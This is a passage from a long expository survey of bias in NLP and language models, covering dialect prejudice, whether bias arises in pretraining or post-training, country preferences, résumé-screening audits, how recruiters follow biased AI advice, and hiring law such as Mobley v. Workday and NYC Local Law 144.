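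Peer reviews provide more direct evidence. Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, used a language model to search 15,645 reviews for comments that judged a paper by its language instead of its merits. They counted both unfair criticism, such as demanding Japanese data from a study explicitly limited to Korean, and empty praise for choosing a neglected language. The model flagged 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, compared with 0.4% of reviews of papers on English. Negative comments outnumbered positive ones by more than two to one.

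The most common complaint was that a paper had not shown that its method worked in other languages, a claim the paper had not made. Barkhordar and colleagues found this complaint in about 6.7% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language and 0.3% of reviews of papers on English, a roughly twentyfold difference. Because most of the reviews were of accepted papers, they cannot show how often such comments led to a rejection. They also cannot explain why English became the standard.

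Another possible explanation is colonial history. *A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (2023) argues that researchers who keep reusing existing datasets concentrate on languages of the Global North and magnify the biases in those datasets. It found that the variety of languages in NLP papers has increased, but the inequality between them has never fallen below the level it calls extreme. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) found that resources cluster around institutional languages with many speakers. Colonial governments influenced which languages many countries use in schools, courts and offices, so colonial history could explain this pattern, but so could wealth or the supply of text. To isolate the effect of colonial rule, researchers could compare languages with similar numbers of speakers and similar economic output but different colonial histories.

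These explanations overlap because they describe different stages of the same process. Colonial rule and later policy affected which languages institutions use. Those institutions produce text and pay for research, and reviewers then treat the language with the most text and research as normal. The evidence is strongest for the link between wealth and the number of papers and for unequal treatment in reviews, and weakest for how much each cause contributes.

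### Multilingual models in 2025 and 2026

Large multilingual models weaken the link between a language's own data and the quality of its technology, because they can apply some of what they learn from one language to another. Joshi and colleagues expected this to help languages with plenty of text and few labelled datasets, but not those in class 0. The 2021 scores are therefore a poor guide to today's models, and it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

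NLP research has not clearly become less focused on English. Barkhordar and colleagues classed 78% of 7,906 papers, mostly from 2023 to 2025, as studies of English alone. That share is higher than the one at the 2021 conference, but the figures may not be comparable because Barkhordar and colleagues inferred the language from titles and abstracts. Only 350 papers studied a single language other than English, and about half of those studied Chinese.

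Developers in smaller language communities are also building what general-purpose models lack. The *EstLLM* team trained existing multilingual models further on Estonian. *SomaliWeb v1* showed that its corpus lets a computer represent Somali text more compactly, but its developers had not yet trained a language model on it. The South African corpus covers all eleven of the country's official written languages. Its builders tried limiting the amount of English to balance the mixture, but kept the natural proportions because they did not want to discard usable text.

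## Large language models: pretraining or post-training

Web filters help determine which text a language model is pretrained on. A bias in the finished assistant could come from pretraining or from post-training, which uses example answers and human ratings. The source matters in practice because few organisations can afford to repeat the pretraining of a large model, but many can change a post-training dataset. Researchers have therefore compared models before and after post-training. Their evidence indicates that prejudice against African American English comes mostly from pretraining and that preferences between countries come mostly from post-training, though the second finding is less certain than the best-known study suggests.

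### Judging a speaker by a tweet

Linguists have long studied attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They inserted 2,019 tweets in African American English, and a standard American English translation of each, one at a time into prompts that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says ... tends to be". They then recorded the probability the model assigned to continuations such as "lazy" or "intelligent".

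For each word $x$, they calculated

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the prompt with the $i$-th tweet in African American English and $s_i$ is the prompt with its translation. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.4% after a tweet and 0.2% after the translation, the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69. A positive average means that the model associates the word more with the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, because real speakers differ in what they write about as well as how they write it. The results were similar, so they combined them.

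Hofmann and colleagues tested which adjectives twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated with African American English. The adjectives came from a series of surveys, begun in 1933, in which Americans chose the five words from a list that best described an ethnic group. The five adjectives that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 associated most with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the top five for Black Americans in 1933 and 1951. When the prompts explicitly named Black people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

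Hofmann and colleagues describe the hidden stereotypes as more negative than any researchers have recorded in people. The comparison is uneven because the survey participants described a named group, while the models described the unnamed writer of a tweet. People judging the same tweets might also have been harsher than people answering a survey about race.

In other experiments, the models had to make decisions. They gave most of 84 occupations a slightly lower probability after a tweet in the dialect than after one in standard English, by about 4% on average. The occupations they associated least with the dialect included professor, psychologist and economist, and those they associated most with it included cook, soldier and guard. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard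 English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English. The tweets were unrelated to any crime, so the experiment isolates the effect of dialect but cannot show how large that effect would be alongside real evidence.

Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors to check whether the models were reacting negatively to unusual spelling or grammar in general. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against deviations from the standard could adequately explain the results. Eight individual features of African American English, including the habitual "be", each evoked the stereotypes.

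### What human feedback changed

To find out whether post-training removes the prejudice, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. They measured how strongly each model expressed the stereotypes of 1933, and how favourable its top five adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
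|---|---|---|
| Strength of stereotypes, race named | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Favourability, race named | 0.221 | 1.047 |
| Strength of stereotypes, dialect only | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Favourability, dialect only | −1.146 | −1.029 |

Only the two changes for openly named race are statistically significant, not the two for dialect. Human feedback seems to have improved the model's statements about Black people while leaving its prejudice against the dialect in place. The gap between open and hidden prejudice widened only because the answers about openly named race improved. In their discussion, Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained with human feedback show stronger hidden prejudice, but this test does not support that claim.

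They attribute the pattern to which prejudices developers notice. Pretraining text contains both open racism and mockery of African American English. Developers know about the open racism, so they filter it out and train models to avoid it. But the common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally, so the prejudice against African American English remains. On this account, that prejudice comes from the pretraining text, and post-training fails to correct it.

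The account is plausible, but it is based on a comparison of only one pair of models. OpenAI had also trained the GPT-3.5 series on newer text and on code, so human feedback was not the only difference between them. Another result supports the account indirectly. Larger models predicted text in the dialect better but showed more hidden prejudice, so unfamiliarity with the dialect is unlikely to be the whole cause.

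### Newer models and other dialects

Three later models still show the prejudice. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same tweets but asked Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model to rate each from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three rated the standard English versions more favourably. The gaps generally grew when a model was given both versions together, as it might be when comparing two job applicants. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently.

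Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in made the side-by-side gaps even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and the OpenAI model. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier finding that models give more favourable judgments when identity is explicit. But Hofmann and colleagues named a race and showed no tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and showed a tweet written in it. A model could have learned to describe Black people favourably and still rate writing labelled as nonstandard as less articulate.

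Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce Llama's bias with further training. Using about 2,000 pairs of tweets, they trained it to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for half of the twelve traits but grew for others, including aggression and rudeness. Post-training aimed at the problem therefore had only partial success, at least with this method and amount of data.

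In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions of Large Language Models* (2026), Abdullah and Orji had ten open models consider the writer of a sentence as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Each of 260 sentences appeared in standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. Negative adjectives were about 17% more probable for African American English than for standard American English and about 13% more probable for Nigerian Pidgin, but about 15% less probable for Nigerian Standard English. The two Nigerian varieties share a nationality but differ in prestige, so nationality alone cannot explain the difference between them.

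These effects are small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial information, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the probabilities shifted only modestly less. Some opposites also became more likely together, so that a roommate who used Nigerian Pidgin was more likely to be described as both "loud" and "quiet". The varieties that were hardest for the models to predict received the most negative adjectives, which suggests that unfamiliarity does contribute. If so, more text in these varieties might help, whereas if the cause is stereotypes in the text, different text would be needed. But four varieties are too few to separate the two explanations, and a language model had written the Nigerian versions.

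Prejudice against a speaker is also different from a preference for standard English. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six post-trained models chose between two continuations of a tweet. All six tended to prefer the one in standard English even when the tweet began in African American English, especially where it contained constructions such as "ain't nobody". The researchers reduced this preference by adjusting the models' internal activity while they ran, without retraining them. This worked better than a short course of extra training, but it does not show which stage of training created the preference. The effect of dialect also does not always look like a penalty. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two models refused more requests from users who said they were Black, but almost none that came with an instruction in African American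 English.

### The models that grade answers

Post-training may add prejudice to a language model as well as leave existing prejudice in place. In one common method, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they would choose. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers in a dialect, it can pass that penalty on to every assistant trained with it.

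In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They converted the prompts and answers into African American English using grammar and spelling rules. Every model then picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In standard English, a reward model preferred the answer that refused. After the conversion removed "is" and the possessive ending, it preferred the answer that gave a PIN.

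All 17 models also gave higher scores to the standard English versions of the same answers. On pairs of texts written by people, however, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored standard English higher and two had no clear preference. Unnatural wording may therefore explain part of the first result, since readers had rated one conversion tool's output as only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5. The human-written texts were also an imperfect test, because they were mostly tweets scored without a prompt, and reward models normally grade answers to a question.

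Even when the prompt was in African American English, all 17 models favoured an answer in standard English. The earlier research on chatbot preferences suggests that some users may welcome this. The fall in accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the models became worse at recognising a helpful or safe answer.

Mire and colleagues think the scarcity of African American English in the preference data may partly explain the fall. But developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so the problem may come from pretraining. Researchers could separate these causes by training reward models from the same pretrained model on preference data with different amounts of the dialect.

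### Seven models before and after

The strongest claim that bias comes from post-training concerns how models judge countries. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven pairs of open models, each from a different developer. Each pair had a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and the chat model made from it. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has crossed its border. The models had to name the country that had acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, the one that had acted less justifiably.

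Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and based their main results on 31 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually reversed when the question did. They reported the results as log-odds, $\log P(A) - \log P(B)$, where $A$ and $B$ are the two possible answers. Zero means an even choice, and +2.91 means odds of about 18 to 1. These are the scores for China, with English prompts, of the four models made by Chinese developers:

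| Model | Developer | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

Three of the four Chinese models moved towards China. The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, moved away from it by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models therefore moved towards their developer's side. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, contrary to the usual assumption that models inherit it from their pretraining text.

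For Qwen, this is good evidence that whatever Alibaba did between the two versions produced the preference or brought it out. Both versions answered nearly every question with one of the two options, and the base model's score was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat model kept a good part of the preference even when told to answer as neutrally as possible, scoring +1.37 instead of +3.09 on one of the two questions. It also favoured an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one called Bretherland. It can't have learned about Zhaodong's foreign policy, so it must have been responding to the name alone.

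The evidence for the general claim is weaker. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives a probability of 3.2%, but much of the average shift comes from Qwen. Qwen is also the only model that ended up clearly in favour of China. GLM's base model was unusually biased, and Bladon and Bent suspect that its developer had mixed instruction data into pretraining. Mistral's base model almost never answered with one of the two options, so its score means little.

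"The developer's side" is also a loose description of what Mistral's French chat model did. The model scored −1.46 for *France* in English and favoured France, at +0.45, only when Bladon and Bent asked in French. One French model is too little evidence to tell whether other models behave differently in their developer's language.

Small changes to the test also affected the scores. When Qwen first had to explain its reasoning in a sentence or two, its score for China fell from +2.91 to +0.84, and its final choices were almost evenly divided. GLM's score fell from −0.10 to −2.47, which is strongly against China. The first score measures which answer a model leans towards when it must reply at once. The second test may be more relevant to people who use a chat assistant, since they usually see a longer answer.

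### Swapping the post-training data

Comparing base and chat models leaves open the possibility that pretraining creates a tendency that shows only after the model has learned to follow instructions. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to test this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). For example, a model with a framing bias prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are the same.

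Researchers in one study used two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, each with its own instruction dataset. They trained each model on both datasets, with three random starting points per combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases if the biases came from the instruction data, whereas models that started from the same pretrained model should if the biases came from pretraining.

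The models grouped more strongly by pretrained model than by instruction dataset. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the models fell into groups, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction dataset 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. A plot of models that other people had made from Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction data only adjusts them.

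A score of 0.104 is low, so even the better grouping fits the models only loosely. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here includes those differences as well as the training text. The extra training was relatively light, because Itzhak and colleagues adjusted only a limited set of added parameters and cut one instruction dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. They did not test training on human preferences. These choices may have made post-training look less important than it is in a commercial chat model.

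### How both answers can be right

One of the biases in this experiment, belief bias, is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, the scores before and after each model's original instruction training were as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

Instruction training brought out the bias, but pretraining largely determined its direction. Both models started close to zero and acquired a clear bias, as Qwen did, which on its own would suggest that post-training was responsible. But after the swap, most of the models built on OLMo still had negative scores, and most of those built on T5 still had positive ones.

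The two studies therefore answer different questions. Bladon and Bent asked what changes when a developer post-trains a model, while Itzhak and colleagues asked whether pretraining or post-training accounts for the differences between finished models. As in the hospital case, the cause researchers identify depends on what they compare. To apply Itzhak and colleagues' test to countries, researchers would have to give Alibaba's post-training data to Meta's base model and Meta's to Qwen's base model. Developers have not disclosed enough about their post-training to allow this. Until someone runs such a test, it remains possible, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge, that Qwen's base model already contained the preference in a form their questions could not detect.

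The kind of bias probably also matters. Framing effects occur throughout human writing, and few developers try to change them. Developers have more reason to control what an assistant says about governments and explicitly named social groups, so post-training is more likely to alter those answers. Prejudice against a dialect is similar to framing effects because developers rarely look for it.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) shows how much post-training can change a model's answers about named groups. In one survey, people and models played a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. A large Llama base model rated them 0.18 points lower, while its post-trained version rated them 0.05 points higher. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words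 such as "trans" trigger polite answers the models learned in post-training. They did not test this directly, but similar reversals occur when models assess job applicants.

The same models still gave stereotyped answers on a benchmark called BBQ, which asks questions such as which of two people did something when the text does not say. Weeber and colleagues write that base models were more biased than post-trained ones on this test. Their overall scores, where a higher number means more stereotyped answers, bear this out only for Qwen:

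| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama 8B | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Llama 70B | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 8B | 12.0 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 10.9 | 3.7 |

Post-training may have made Mistral and the smaller Llama more prejudiced. But a base model that can barely do the task will answer almost at random, and random answers also give a bias score close to zero. Any study that finds a neutral base model has to rule this out, for instance by including questions with an obvious answer.

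Varying the question is another way to separate a lasting tendency from a passing one. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) did this for a harmless bias, the habit of repeating one answer where many would do. When they asked a model to choose a random popular butterfly, it always said "Monarch". They put the same question in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They called a bias deep if the model usually still gave its original answer in these settings, and shallow if it did not. Because the developers of Olmo 3 publish the model as it stood after each of its four training stages, Vo and colleagues could track the biases from stage to stage. The table gives the share of 4,442 questions with each kind of bias.

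| After this stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Training on example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| Training on preferred answers | about the same | higher |
| Training with automatically checked rewards | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep biases come from pretraining, and most of the shallow ones from post-training. A researcher who asked each question in only one way would have seen the total rise from 17.8% to 51.5% and might have concluded that post-training was the main source. These figures concern butterflies and random numbers, so they don't apply to social groups, but the method could. If Qwen's preference for China disappeared in many everyday settings, it would be a less serious problem than its score suggests.

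### "The humans, not the data"

Bladon and Bent's experiment compares two stages of training. Their title contrasts people with data, but post-training is also largely training on data. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether the preference came from the examples, the annotators' choices, the training method or some later safety training.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show directly that the data matter in post-training. They took American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They then post-trained three base models on eleven datasets, in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The models' answers followed the mixture, and on questions covered in training, the group with the majority of the examples received an even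 larger share of the models' answers. As with the captioning program that always guessed the majority, the result depended on both the data and the procedure. The exaggeration was weaker with some training methods, and when the model reasoned before answering.

The training method also affected how easily a preference could be undone. Liu and colleagues retrained models that already favoured one party. Training on balanced example answers made the models roughly even-handed. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers left most of the old preference in place even when the data were balanced, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of examples from the other side.

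A more accurate contrast would be between text that developers mostly find and text that they commission or select for a purpose. Even this is a matter of degree, since developers also choose web filters and blocklists, but it affects responsibility. A company may be unable to remove a stereotype from billions of web pages it didn't write, but it chooses the examples in its post-training set, writes the annotators' instructions and decides when the result is good enough to release. It can also ask the model the same questions before and after post-training. If a preference appears in between, the company could have noticed and changed it, whether or not it wanted it. Bladon and Bent cannot tell whether such a preference was a deliberate aim or a side effect of training for something else, such as politeness or caution.

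Intention is central to the American government's version of this argument. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites the example of a system that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures, which it attributes to the developer's decision to put diversity ahead of accuracy. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on the order and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Tests like those on Qwen could show an agency that a model favours one side, but the agency would need records of how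 the developer chose its post-training data to establish that the developer intended this.

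## Résumé screening and the people who use it

Papers on bias have most often used hiring as their hypothetical example of harm, but Blodgett and colleagues found that they rarely measured it. Researchers have since tested hiring decisions directly by giving language models applications that differ only in a name or another personal detail. Some models favoured White men, while others favoured women and Black applicants. The outcome for applicants also depends on the people who read the model's advice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

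### How a model ranks or scores applicants

Recruiters can rank applicants with an embedding model, which represents a whole document as a vector, much as older embeddings represented a word. The program sorts the résumés by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the job description's vector, and the recruiter reads the ones at the top. Recruiters can instead give a chat model the job description and one or more applications, and ask it whether to invite an applicant to a phone interview or which of two applicants to choose.

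Neither method requires records of the employer's past decisions. The program in the hospital example learned its penalty from recruiters' marks, but the models in these audits had no such marks to learn from. Any bias must come from their general training or from how the researchers set up the test.

### Ranking by name

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They put a name at the top of each résumé, using 20 first names for each of four groups. The surname was always Williams, and people with that surname are about as likely to be Black as White. For every job description, they selected the top 10% of résumés and tested whether the groups were equally represented. Each combination of model and occupation counted as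 one test.

| Names compared | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male, female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male, Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White female, Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black female, Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White male, White female | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

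These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. The 100% means that White men's names did better than Black men's in every combination of model and occupation, but it doesn't measure how much better.

The models' preferences did not match the demographics of each occupation. The only model that favoured women's names did so for engineers, only 15.4% of whom are women. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat White and male as the default, whatever the job.

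How common a name is also mattered. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen White names about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the Black names, to imitate the US population. When they used White names about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed: the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have been penalising rare names rather than names associated with Black people. If Black applicants' names are usually rarer, they would lose out either way, but someone trying to repair the models would need to know which explanation is right. All three models were built on the same pretrained model, Mistral 7B, so others may behave differently.

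### Chat models that favour women and Black applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level jobs. The profiles in a pair differed only in the name, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, accepted White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

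These gaps are small because the name usually made no difference. Even GPT-3.5 gave both profiles the same answer in 94% of the pairs. Gao and colleagues think changes in post-training explain the reversal, but they tested only one model from 2023 and no base models.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared base and post-trained models in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They tested 29 models on 177 occupations and explicitly stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones. They chose disabled candidates 6% less often than others. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar figure for gender: women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men.

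In ten matched pairs of models, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because the base models hardly responded to anything, including the candidates' qualifications. Post-training also raised the weight of each qualification by 235% to 352%, so part of the increase in bias may mean that the models had learned to do the task. Relative to the weight of qualifications, the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat, while the disability penalty shrank.

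Wang and colleagues trace the different treatment of disability partly to the post-training data. In the safety examples for the Olmo 3 model family, texts advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than texts advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. This is only a correlation. To test whether the shortage contributes to the different treatment, researchers would have to add such texts and retrain the model.

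Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found that post-training had much less effect on race and gender bias. They had ten models choose between two applicants, using names to signal race and gender and graduation years to signal age. Post-training moved the models towards women and Black applicants by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and a few outliers explain most of that. Two of the base models were biased against Black applicants by about seven points, and post-training removed nearly all of this gap. The change for age was more consistent. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to applicants over 45, and the average shift across all ten was 3.6 points.

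### Why the direction changes

The researchers used different models, applications and questions, so it is hard to say exactly why their results differ. The type of model is one likely reason, since developers post-train chat models on how to talk about people but train embedding models to match related texts.

How an application reveals a trait probably matters too. Hofmann and colleagues found favourable answers when a prompt named Black people and unfavourable ones when it only quoted a tweet in African American English. In a hiring survey by Weeber and colleagues, language models preferred women to men, and the Llama and Mistral models preferred African Americans to White applicants. American participants who judged the same descriptions showed neither preference. Weeber and colleagues suspect that models learn polite answers in post-training. That would also fit the larger effects in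 Wang and colleagues' experiment, which stated race outright, and the smaller ones in Bone and colleagues' experiment, which used names.

Models may have learned to avoid stereotyped answers about race more than about age. On BBQ, a benchmark that measures such answers, Weeber and colleagues' large post-trained Llama model scored 32.1 for age and 1.6 for race.

Making a test more realistic can also change the result. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, and interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that adding a name to a résumé raised its score with some models and lowered it with others,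 partly depending on the résumé. An employer therefore cannot learn much about its own system from a published average and needs to test the model with its own prompt and job descriptions.

### How closely people follow biased advice

Wilson and colleagues studied what happens when a person makes the final choice. They analysed the choices of 528 people from an online survey platform. Each participant saw five candidates for a job, two of them White, two from one other racial group and one clearly unqualified. The participants had four minutes to choose three. In some rounds they also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system, but that the researchers had biased by a set amount. The moderate bias imitated what real embedding models had done. These are the results for high-status jobs:

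| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants' probability of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

The participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and resisted severe bias only slightly. Even those who called the recommendations poor shifted towards them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand seemed to make participants choose candidates who defied racial stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

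The design made the advice unusually easy to follow. The four qualified candidates were about equally good, and anyone who chose three of the five and left out the unqualified one had to favour one group. The recommendations were often the only reason to prefer either group. The experiment shows that biased advice can decide close cases, but not that people would accept a much weaker candidate because a program recommended them. The participants also weren't professional recruiters with a stake in the result.

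*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the database themselves produced lists that were fairer to women and men than the AI system's, and more human deliberation led to fairer results. This is compatible with the experiment, because a recruiter who searches independently isn't reacting to a recommendation. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. The two findings suggest a more specific rule requiring recruiters to make their own selection before they see the program's.

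### Human recruiters as the alternative

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment treated the groups about equally when they had no advice, but real employers do not. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment, the 50% advantage for White names amounted to about 3.2 percentage points, because few applicants of either group heard back. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. Gao and colleagues put the gap in favour of White names at 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, while Bone and colleagues put it at 2.1%. By the higher figure, GPT-3.5 was about as biased as those companies.

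Wang and colleagues compared their post-trained models with averages from many such experiments:

| Group | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with White candidates | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more |
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled compared with other candidates | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

Replacing a typical recruiter with one of these models might therefore reduce discrimination against Black and disabled applicants while increasing the preference for women. The comparison is rough because the employers read full applications without knowing they were in an experiment, while the models received short profiles that stated each trait.

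Human discrimination also varies more between employers. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced company may do well at another, but this is less likely if every company uses a similar model. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models chose the other candidate most of the time. If the models had decided independently, with even odds, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual rates were 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained ones. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Each applicant had only one competitor, however, so these figures do not measure how many people would fail to find any job.

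### Vendors and employers in law

A model cannot be sued, so the law has to place responsibility on the company that sells it or the employer that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, disabled and over 40, sued the seller, the software company Workday, in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). In July 2024, the court let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, which would make the company subject to laws written mainly for employers.

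In June 2026, a federal judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The company had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it would expose a Californian company to the laws of every other state and country, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

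New York City's Local Law 144 puts the main duty on the employer. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer that relies on an automated tool for hiring must have an independent auditor test it every year and must publish a summary. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

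$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a model chooses women 13% more often than men, the ratio for men is $1/1.13$, or about 0.88. The employer has to publish this figure, but the law sets no minimum. The law requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability, so an audit could miss the penalties that Bone and colleagues and Wang and colleagues found. An audit of one employer's tool also can't reveal that other employers' tools reject the same people. For this reason, Bone and colleagues want regulators to run standard audits across companies.

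The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. The law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

### What an even-handed model would leave in place

Suppose two groups, A and B, each contain 500 people who could do a job. The wording of the advertisement puts off half of group B, so 500 people from A and 250 from B apply. The application form then rejects everyone without a degree, although the work doesn't require one. Of the applicants, 60% from A and 40% from B have a degree, which leaves 300 and 100. A model then chooses one in ten from each group, 30 from A and 10 from B. The model's impact ratio is 1, but a capable person from B had only a third of the chance of being chosen that a capable person from A had.

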